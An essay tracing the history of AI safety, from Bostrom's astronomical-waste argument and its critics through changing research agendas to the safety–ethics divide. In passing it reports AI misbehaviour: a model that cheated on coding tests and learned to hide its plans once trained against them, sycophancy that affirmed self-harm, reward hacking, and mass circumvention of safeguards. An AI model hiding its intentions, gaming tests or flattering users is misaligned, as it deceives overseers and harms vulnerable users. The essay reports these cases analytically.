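In the blog post *Astronomical Waste*, the investor Peter (2007) drew the lesson that philanthropy should mainly go to preventing the extinction of intelligent life. Bostrom had used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of delaying expansion, but later writers have typically used it for the cost of never expanding, according to the EA Forum's *astronomical waste*.

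### The universe in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to show that a civilisation could set out for every reachable galaxy at once. They used Drexler's method of exploratory engineering and included a diagram he supplied. Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and put solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, and the collectors supply power for more mining. This growth is exponential and would use up Mercury in 31 years.

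The collectors then power launchers that fire probes straight at other galaxies. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, probes can reach about 760 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of reach. Each galaxy gets two probes, in case dust destroys one. Each probe weighs 15 tons, nearly all of it fuel and rocket for slowing down, and delivers a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Launching all the probes takes as much energy as the collectors gather in six hours.

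The 30-gram figure is a guess based on nature. A one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg thought a somewhat heavier machine might be able to copy itself on an asteroid. They took their upper limit, 500 tons, from Freitas's much more cautious design. With a machine of that weight, the six hours become 11,400 years, which Armstrong and Sandberg point out is still trivial on a cosmic scale.

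The next year Bostrom used two of the same speeds in *Superintelligence* to estimate the cosmic endowment. At half the speed of light, probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and at 99 per cent about 2 × 10^20. *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints his assumptions for biological people, which are that one star in ten has or could have a habitable planet, and that each planet supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, with each person living a century. For the faster probes this gives about 10^35 lives. For emulated people, *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives at least 10^58. Bostrom wrote that if a single teardrop of joy represented the happiness of each of these lives, the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and he wanted to be sure that they were tears of joy.

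In March 2026 a reader of the same passage called 10^58 "a conservative lower bound". That is correct only if someone can build a small machine that survives the trip and copies itself on arrival. Otherwise, the true number is far lower.

### How long would safety last?

Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the shutdown problem, has made the most careful objections to these calculations. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he asked what humanity gains by surviving this century if the next is just as dangerous. The table shows how many centuries humanity can expect to survive under three assumptions about risk.

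| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected centuries with no risk this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

If the risk stays constant, removing all of it for a century is worth exactly one more century, however high or low the risk is. An astronomical gain requires something like the last row, in which the present is unusually dangerous and the future very safe. People who believe that extinction is likely therefore need a further belief, that the danger will soon be over. (Growth helps somewhat. If the value of each century rises with the volume of space that people have settled, removing a 20 per cent risk is worth about 600 times as much as the first century, which is a lot but nothing like 10^35.)

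Space colonies are one reason to expect a safer future, because a plague or a war on one planet need not reach the others. Moravec similarly argued that a growing culture can outrun its disasters. But colonies that can survive without Earth are probably a long way off, and they would offer little protection against a hostile AI that can also travel between planets. Some researchers instead expect a well-designed superintelligence to end the danger, so their argument that the future has astronomical value depends on the success of the project they are worried about.

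Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* examines Bostrom's 2013 calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, even if people never leave Earth. Thorstad points out that such figures treat the risk over a billion years as a single quantity that someone could lower slightly. A billion years is ten million centuries, so to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, people would have to keep the average risk below about 1 in 540,000 per century. Ord's estimate for the present century is one in six. Thorstad adds that the calculations often ignore the dangers that remain after people deal with one of them, and assume that populations will grow as large as their planets can support.

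A defender can answer that nobody knows how dangerous later centuries will be. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the last row of the table is right and a 90 per cent chance that the first row is, the expected gain is still about 201 centuries. This reply works, but 200 of those centuries come from an assumption the defender thinks is probably false.

### Small chances of enormous value

Bostrom (2009) wrote a dialogue that shows where such reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal finds the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later showed that rejecting this reasoning also has unattractive consequences. Anyone who refuses such bets must at some point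 turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a very slight drop in its probability, or else have circular preferences.

People who worry about AI usually reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Yudkowsky has said that he rejects arguments that depend on minute chances. This is a fair answer about the risk itself, but any one donor or researcher has only a tiny effect on it, as a single voter does on an election. A voter also knows which candidate the vote helps, while a donor or researcher may not know whether their work reduces the risk. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that hurrying to build a seed AI would save the world, but within a few years he thought that doing so might have destroyed it. Multiplying by 10^58 increases the harm from such a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

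Becker disputes the physical assumptions behind space colonisation in *More Everything Forever*, describing Mars as a place with too much radiation, too little gravity, no breathable air and poisonous soil. His case is convincing against anyone who promises a city there soon, and the two decades O'Neill gave for building a colony ended in 1994 without one. It is weaker against uncrewed probes with millions of years to travel. It also matters less to the moral argument than it seems to, because someone who cares about future lives has a strong reason to prevent extinction even if nobody ever leaves Earth. If ten billion people were alive on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^17 lives, more than ten million times the number of people alive now.

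### The people alive now

Bostrom also considered how much extinction should matter to someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. In 2003 extinction would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. He put this loss "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction is very important, but not more important than everything else.

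At the probabilities of extinction that many AI researchers now give, the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that the US government could spend $400 billion to reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the next decade by a tenth of a percentage point and still pass its usual cost-benefit test. They counted only American lives and did not include any benefit from space colonisation. The spending comes to about $1.2 million for each life saved, and US agencies routinely spend several times as much.

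But caring only about people alive now can also be a reason to move quickly. In 2003 Bostrom noted that people alive now would benefit from advanced technology only if it arrived in their lifetimes, so they would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe. He returned to the point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left might rationally accept a 20 per cent chance of death for an 80 per cent chance of living a thousand years. In many of his models, people alive today do best if the technology is developed fast and there is then a brief pause before it is fully used.

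The conclusion depends on the assumed thousand-year lifespan. A reader who doubts that AI will cure ageing has far less to gain from haste, and even a reader who expects a cure might prefer to wait if waiting makes AI safer. Still, the two moral views differ here in a way that early AI safety researchers rarely had to face, because people who count 10^35 future lives have more reason to be patient.

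### What the future would be worth, and who would own it

Survival has little value if the future is bad. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that improving the future may matter more than preventing extinction. If people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of what they could, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing the risk of extinction raises it to 10 per cent. Fixing everything else instead raises it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large. The example relies on a demanding idea of the best future, and nobody knows how to fix everything else. But it uses the same reasoning as *Astronomical Waste* and shifts the priority away from preventing extinction.

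MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already listed the governance of space among the problems to prepare for in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They feared that AI could speed up industry so much that decisions about the solar system's resources would come within decades, and that whoever reached those resources first might keep a permanent advantage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but does not clearly settle whether a company may own what it extracts. American law has allowed this since 2015. The treaty that the L5 Society fought called for an international system to manage such resources.

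In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres for AI. It described the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. A million satellites would fall far short of Dyson's shell, but regulators are now deciding who may use crowded orbits. Rules for sharing resources further out in space are probably easier to agree on while nobody knows who will reach them first.

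### What the argument paid for

The astronomical numbers had little effect on technical research. Researchers can design a shutdown button, study Löb's theorem or estimate the returns to AI research without knowing how many stars a probe can reach, and Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI two years before Bostrom's paper appeared. FHI researchers did spend some of their time on probes and aliens. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might be dormant, because waiting for a colder universe could let them do 10^30 times as much computing. This work continues Dyson's tradition but has no bearing on any existing AI system.

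The argument's effect on funding is easier to trace. Beckstead defended and extended Bostrom's argument in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), and worked at FHI. He then joined Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety. He later ran the FTX Future Fund, which committed more than $100 million before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. These grants had other motives too, and some donors would have funded the work just to protect people alive now. But for about a decade, when few governments or companies took the danger seriously, the argument gave wealthy people a reason to fund a subject that had almost no other support.

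Counting potential future lives probably distorted how early AI safety researchers ranked harms. If 10^35 lives are at stake, a disaster that kills a million people matters mainly for its effect on the chance of extinction, and an AI system that treats job applicants unfairly hardly counts. A funder who counted only people alive today would have had good reason to pay for the same research on shutdown and machines' goals, and would also have had a reason to care about the job applicants.

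## What the books left out, and how the research agenda changed

Donors who accepted Bostrom's argument about the far future still had to choose which research to pay for. Four documents published between 2001 and 2026 list what their writers thought AI safety researchers should study.

In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length design for the goals of a self-improving program. Drexler endorsed it, writing that SIAI had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. In December 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* appeared, MIRI released its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their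 mistakes.

Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, and researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out a very different agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems and sought problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Sodhani (2018) notes that it illustrated all five of its problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner (a negative side effect) or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owner can't inspect every job (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and what it learned in an office may be wrong in a factory (distributional change).

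The most recent agenda came out of conferences in Singapore. More than a hundred people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) revised it after a second meeting in May 2026.

### Where the items came from

The table covers the main topics of the 2001 and 2014 agendas, the five problems of 2016 and the thirteen sections of the 2026 main report. An item counts as linked to a book if the document it comes from cited one of the futurist works, used a term that one of them introduced, or relied on the work of someone who had drawn on them, as Omohundro and Bostrom had. Similarity alone does not count. "Both" means that another field also supplied a substantial part of the item.

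| Agenda | Item | Line leads to | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Very fast self-improvement | Book | Good's argument, Vinge's "Singularity", Drexler's nanotechnology |
| 2001 | How AI minds would differ from human ones | Other | Evolutionary psychology |
| 2001 | Goals that the AI updates from evidence | Other | Bayesian probability |
| 2001 | Goals that survive self-modification | Both | The problem comes from the intelligence explosion, the tools from probability |
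| 2001 | Learning what counts as friendly | Other | Philosophy and probability |
| 2001 | Government policy | Book | Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines; Joy's "relinquishment" |
| 2014 | Realistic world models | Other | Mathematical theories of ideal prediction |
| 2014 | Decision theory | Other | Philosophy and statistics |
| 2014 | Logical uncertainty | Other | Logic and probability |
| 2014 | Vingean reflection | Both | Vinge's essay; Löb's theorem |
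| 2014 | Error tolerance, including corrigibility | Both | Omohundro's drives; expected-utility theory |
| 2014 | Learning what to value | Both | Bostrom's 2014 book; machine learning |
| 2016 | Negative side effects | Other | Machine learning |
| 2016 | Reward hacking | Other | Machine learning and economics |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | Other | Machine learning |
| 2016 | Safe exploration | Other | Machine learning |
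| 2016 | Distributional change | Other | Statistics and machine learning |
| 2026 | System evaluations | Other | Benchmarks and auditing |
| 2026 | Safety of whole organisations | Other | Aviation and nuclear engineering |
| 2026 | Effects on society | Other | Field tests, on the model of drug trials |
| 2026 | Loss of control | Both | Omohundro's question about shutdown; tests of trained models |
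| 2026 | Secure access for outside evaluators | Other | Auditing and computer security |
| 2026 | Specifying what a system should do | Both | A citation of Omohundro; research on learned rewards |
| 2026 | Design and training | Other | Machine learning |
| 2026 | Verification | Other | Software engineering and machine learning |
| 2026 | Monitoring and intervention | Other | Cybersecurity and content moderation |
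| 2026 | Control of highly capable systems | Other | Machine learning |
| 2026 | Monitoring AI across society | Both | Good's "intelligence explosion"; tracking of chips and models |
| 2026 | Response to incidents | Other | Accident reporting and emergency planning |
| 2026 | Rules and institutions for AI agents | Other | Computer security, law and economics |

Nine of the thirty items trace back to a book: three of the six from 2001, three of the six from 2014, none of the five from 2016 and three of the thirteen from 2026. The total falls to six if items linked to a book only through Omohundro are excluded.

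The 2016 row is the easiest to dispute. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects three of the row's problems with the older writers: side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios, and scalable oversight with the supervision of a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues discussed the older writers' work in their survey of related efforts, under the heading "Futurist Community". But they defined each problem in terms that a machine-learning researcher who had never heard of Bostrom could use, so "other" seems the better label.

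Counting items also understates the books' influence because it leaves out why the list was made. MIRI took most of its tools from philosophy, logic and statistics, but Soares and Fallenstein opened by citing Bostrom on superintelligence and Omohundro on why almost any agent would want more resources. Without those arguments, few people would have considered the reasoning of idealised agents an urgent problem.

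The books' influence on vocabulary also outlasted their influence on topics. Both Singapore documents credit Gubrud, Legg and Bostrom for the definitions of artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and intelligence. Gubrud, a physicist, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in the same paper whose warning about a nanotechnology arms race helped to convince Yudkowsky in 2000. Some of the old organisations took part too. A MIRI employee contributed to the 2025 document, and the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's $10 million, had a seat on the 2026 steering committee.

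### Theory first

MIRI's agenda rested on Soares and Fallenstein's argument that where mistakes can cost lives, "it is crucial that the theory come first". They accepted that engineers often build something before anyone has a theory of it. They compared their task with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could run it, but it defined what programmers' practical shortcuts were meant to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

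The best existing candidate came from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor. It observes the world as a series of binary digits, considers every program that could have produced the digits so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent that also acts. Both versions place the system outside the world it studies. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, which it might damage or take over. An agent that scores well on Hutter's measure may also seize control of its own inputs, so that it receives high rewards whatever happens outside.

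Goals raise another difficulty. Suppose someone tells a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the machine later adopts a better theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new theory. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification.

Their problem in decision theory is easiest to see when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each, and an agent that defects gets 1. The agent should take into account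 that the two must act alike, but nobody could say how to do this in general, for example when the opponent is the same program written in another language or makes the same move as the agent only 98 per cent of the time.

These are real problems, and a program that interacts with copies of itself is no longer unusual. But one reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong discussion of the document, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. The reader thought safety and capability would have to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable" for thinking about safety. Legg had objected to Yudkowsky's plans on similar grounds in 2008.

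Researchers have since learned far more about AI systems by testing them than by proving theorems about ideal ones. But the theorists were right about an important problem when Soares and Fallenstein predicted that punishing a learning agent for trying to take control would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it had the advantage. *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025 describes a milder version in a real model, which was cheating on programming tests and had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

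### MIRI changes course

MIRI tried to bring its research closer to the systems companies were building. Taylor et al. (2016) proposed a second agenda, with eight research areas for advanced machine learning. The research aimed either to specify goals better or to limit the damage when the goals are slightly wrong. In 2017 MIRI began another research programme and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it reported that this programme had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths.

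In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. Later that year MIRI and its mathematical research team parted ways, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

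This nearly reversed the plan of 2000, which called for a small team to build AI before nanotechnology arrived and included Yudkowsky's rule against meddling in politics. MIRI now favours a remedy close to the system of international security that Gubrud recommended in the paper Yudkowsky cited.

MIRI took its failure as evidence that the problem is extremely hard. A critic could answer that MIRI chose an unusually hard version of the problem, in which the machine is far more capable than people and the first attempt must succeed. One small group's failure isn't enough to show which view is right, but it is evidence against MIRI's bet that the theory could be worked out before such machines were built.

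### What was missing

These writers and their readers mostly expected programmers to design AI by hand, as in the plan for a seed AI, or engineers to evolve it, as de Garis hoped, or neuroscientists to copy it from a brain. Exceptions included Good, who expected a large neural network that learns from reinforcement, and Kurzweil, who forecast the wide use of neural networks. But hardly anyone asked what would happen if a company trained such a network on much of the world's writing and sold access to it.

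One consequence is that nobody can read the machine's goals. Yudkowsky planned to design a goal system, so in 2001 he could discuss its parts. As Burden and colleagues recount, he later proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever their wishes agree. That is a thoughtful answer to whose values to use, but it works only if there is some way to put those values into the machine.

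Companies instead shape a model's behaviour with examples and ratings. Casper and colleagues write that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so research on alignment in practice deals with behaviour. Training a chatbot to say things people approve of can teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed this fault in a version of its model GPT-4o, which then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

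The books also contained little about gradual release. In the standard scenario, a machine stays in a laboratory until it is suddenly too powerful to stop. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026. Release on that scale exposes many people to a fault at once, but it also produces evidence. For example, talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it.

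The books discussed misuse more than the research agendas suggest. Drexler and Joy both wrote about people who would use self-copying machines as weapons. When their readers turned to AI, they worried mainly about the machine's own goals, perhaps because criminals couldn't control a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control. Current systems quite often do what criminals ask. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Casper and colleagues also cite an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit fakes within a year.

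Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the best such models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Partly for this reason, the 2026 document makes society's resilience one of four main areas, up from a subsection. That topic has no obvious place in a research agenda built around one program in one laboratory.

The books' most serious omission may be competition between companies, although Vinge mentioned it. Casper and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies do so. Better theories of goals would not have prevented those incidents.

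### What someone could have known in 2000

It is easy to blame people for not foreseeing ChatGPT. A fairer comparison is with what researchers had already published when Yudkowsky founded SIAI.

Researchers had published a good deal about learned behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start. This was an example of reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems* discussed eighteen years later. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inferring people's goals from their actions, which is one way to learn values from data. Russell later sat on the committee that planned the Singapore agenda.

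The opacity of neural networks was also a familiar problem. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was among the most accurate. They decided not to use it on patients because a more readable program, trained on the same records, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The network had probably learned the same rule, along with other errors that nobody could see.

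Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, was relevant to AI oversight. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, while they lose the skills needed to handle them. AI developers now face a similar problem because they use AI to supervise other AI and, as Casper and colleagues warn, may struggle to understand their own system of oversight.

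Mainstream AI researchers had also called for work on safety. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous software agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Both Singapore documents quote them. Their concern came from watching programs that could delete files, and can be explained without the influence of futurist books.

A well-read person in 2000 could have listed most of the topics the books left out. Guessing that these topics belonged together would have been much harder, because few experts thought neural networks would lead to general intelligence. Moravec came closer than most, arguing that cheap computing would show which existing methods worked. Someone who combined his hardware forecasts with Ng and Russell's paper could have started a fairly modern research programme, but few people read both literatures.

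### Drexler's correction

Drexler, one of the original writers, later tried to correct the picture of AI as a single agent. He had discussed AI safety around 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write up his ideas, which he did almost thirty years later. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a talk with the same title as his 2019 report for FHI, explained why people had imagined AI this way. They did not know what advanced AI would look like, so they started with humans, the intelligent beings they knew, and abstracted until they had a rational agent with a goal.

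By 2018 researchers could look at real AI systems. Drexler observed that AI is a product of research and development and performs tasks, usually with limited time and resources. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, such as choosing the structure of a neural network, and AI was already doing some of them better than people. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the technology improves faster. This is still a feedback loop like Good's, but it doesn't require a machine that has the goal of improving itself. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, a growing range of services that includes developing new ones.

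Drexler's best example is translation. A superb translation program would require a knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives perhaps better than any person's, but it would only turn one string of characters into another and then stop. Drexler would call such a program superintelligent without calling it an agent.

Drexler also distinguished learning from solving problems, which definitions like Good's combine. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, even if the expert never learns anything again. A developer can likewise train a system and then stop its learning before using it. He therefore saw no need for one machine that learns and does everything.

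He thought a system released on the internet to maximise money could still do great harm, but he worried more about what organisations would do with AI than about what AI would do on its own. For large decisions, he wanted systems to offer people a choice of plans. He also suggested that planners could consult a separate model trained to predict what people would object to.

An audience member objected that agents might be more useful and so more competitive. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued at length in 2016 that systems that act will beat systems that only advise. For example, if a job takes 50 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, approval takes an hour and forty minutes. A rival system that needs only one ten-minute review at the end saves its customer an hour and a half. Drexler answered that "agents are great", and that what matters is which kind of agent and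 how wide its task is.

Agents have since succeeded in the market, as Branwen expected. Casper and colleagues report that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025, and they call OpenClaw, a free agent program, and its offshoots the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Users let such agents control their computers, often with access to private files and e-mail. Some experimental agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. A model is also often more likely to carry out harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs in a chat window.

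Drexler's account nevertheless fits these systems better than the old picture of "the AI" does. A great many of them exist, they work for different people, and most have a task that ends. The Singapore group's companion report on agents recommends giving each one the least access it needs, which is close to his idea of bounded tasks. He was less accurate about the underlying technology, because he expected capabilities to arrive piecemeal in separate services, whereas a single large model now translates, writes software and plans. The boundaries he relied on are therefore mostly limits that a company or user sets, and either can remove them to save time.

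His framing would have been more useful in 1990, but it was still productive because it drew attention to permissions, monitoring and the people who give the orders, all of which researchers can study in existing systems.

### Safety and ethics

Other researchers studied many of the topics that early AI safety left out, including unfair decisions, accountability and harm to people with little power. They usually called their field AI ethics. To measure how far apart the two groups are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety vocabulary, 2,959 used only ethics vocabulary, and 609 used both.

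Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one side, a far higher share than when they shuffled the labels at random. The connections between the two sides depend on a few people. About 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of those connections, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 90.7 per cent.

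The gap is real but may be narrower than the figures suggest. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used both vocabularies. The study also doesn't compare the gap with those between other pairs of neighbouring fields. Vision and speech researchers, for example, may be just as separate without being seen as divided.

Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and ethics research to critical theory, the social study of technology and applied ethics. By their account, ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already harms, while safety researchers complain that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

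The futurist inheritance probably explains much of the first complaint, because people who study present harms naturally resent a calculation in which future lives outweigh those harms. It explains much less about how the division continued. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy and policy, but any paper has to limit its subject, and they chose a different one. Their definition of an accident starts from what the designer intended, which is a habit of engineers, whether or not they have read Moravec. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the five problems against real cases and looks for what such a framework misses.

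Governments have since made a similar distinction for practical reasons. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four from the 2026 edition to focus on risks from the most capable systems, and expected other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, to cover the rest.

By contrast, the Singapore agenda's 2026 guide for policymakers gave child safety and users' mental health the same standing as biological weapons. The agenda also warned developers against "pluralism washing", in which a company adjusts a model to suit many opinions without addressing questions about the company's own power.
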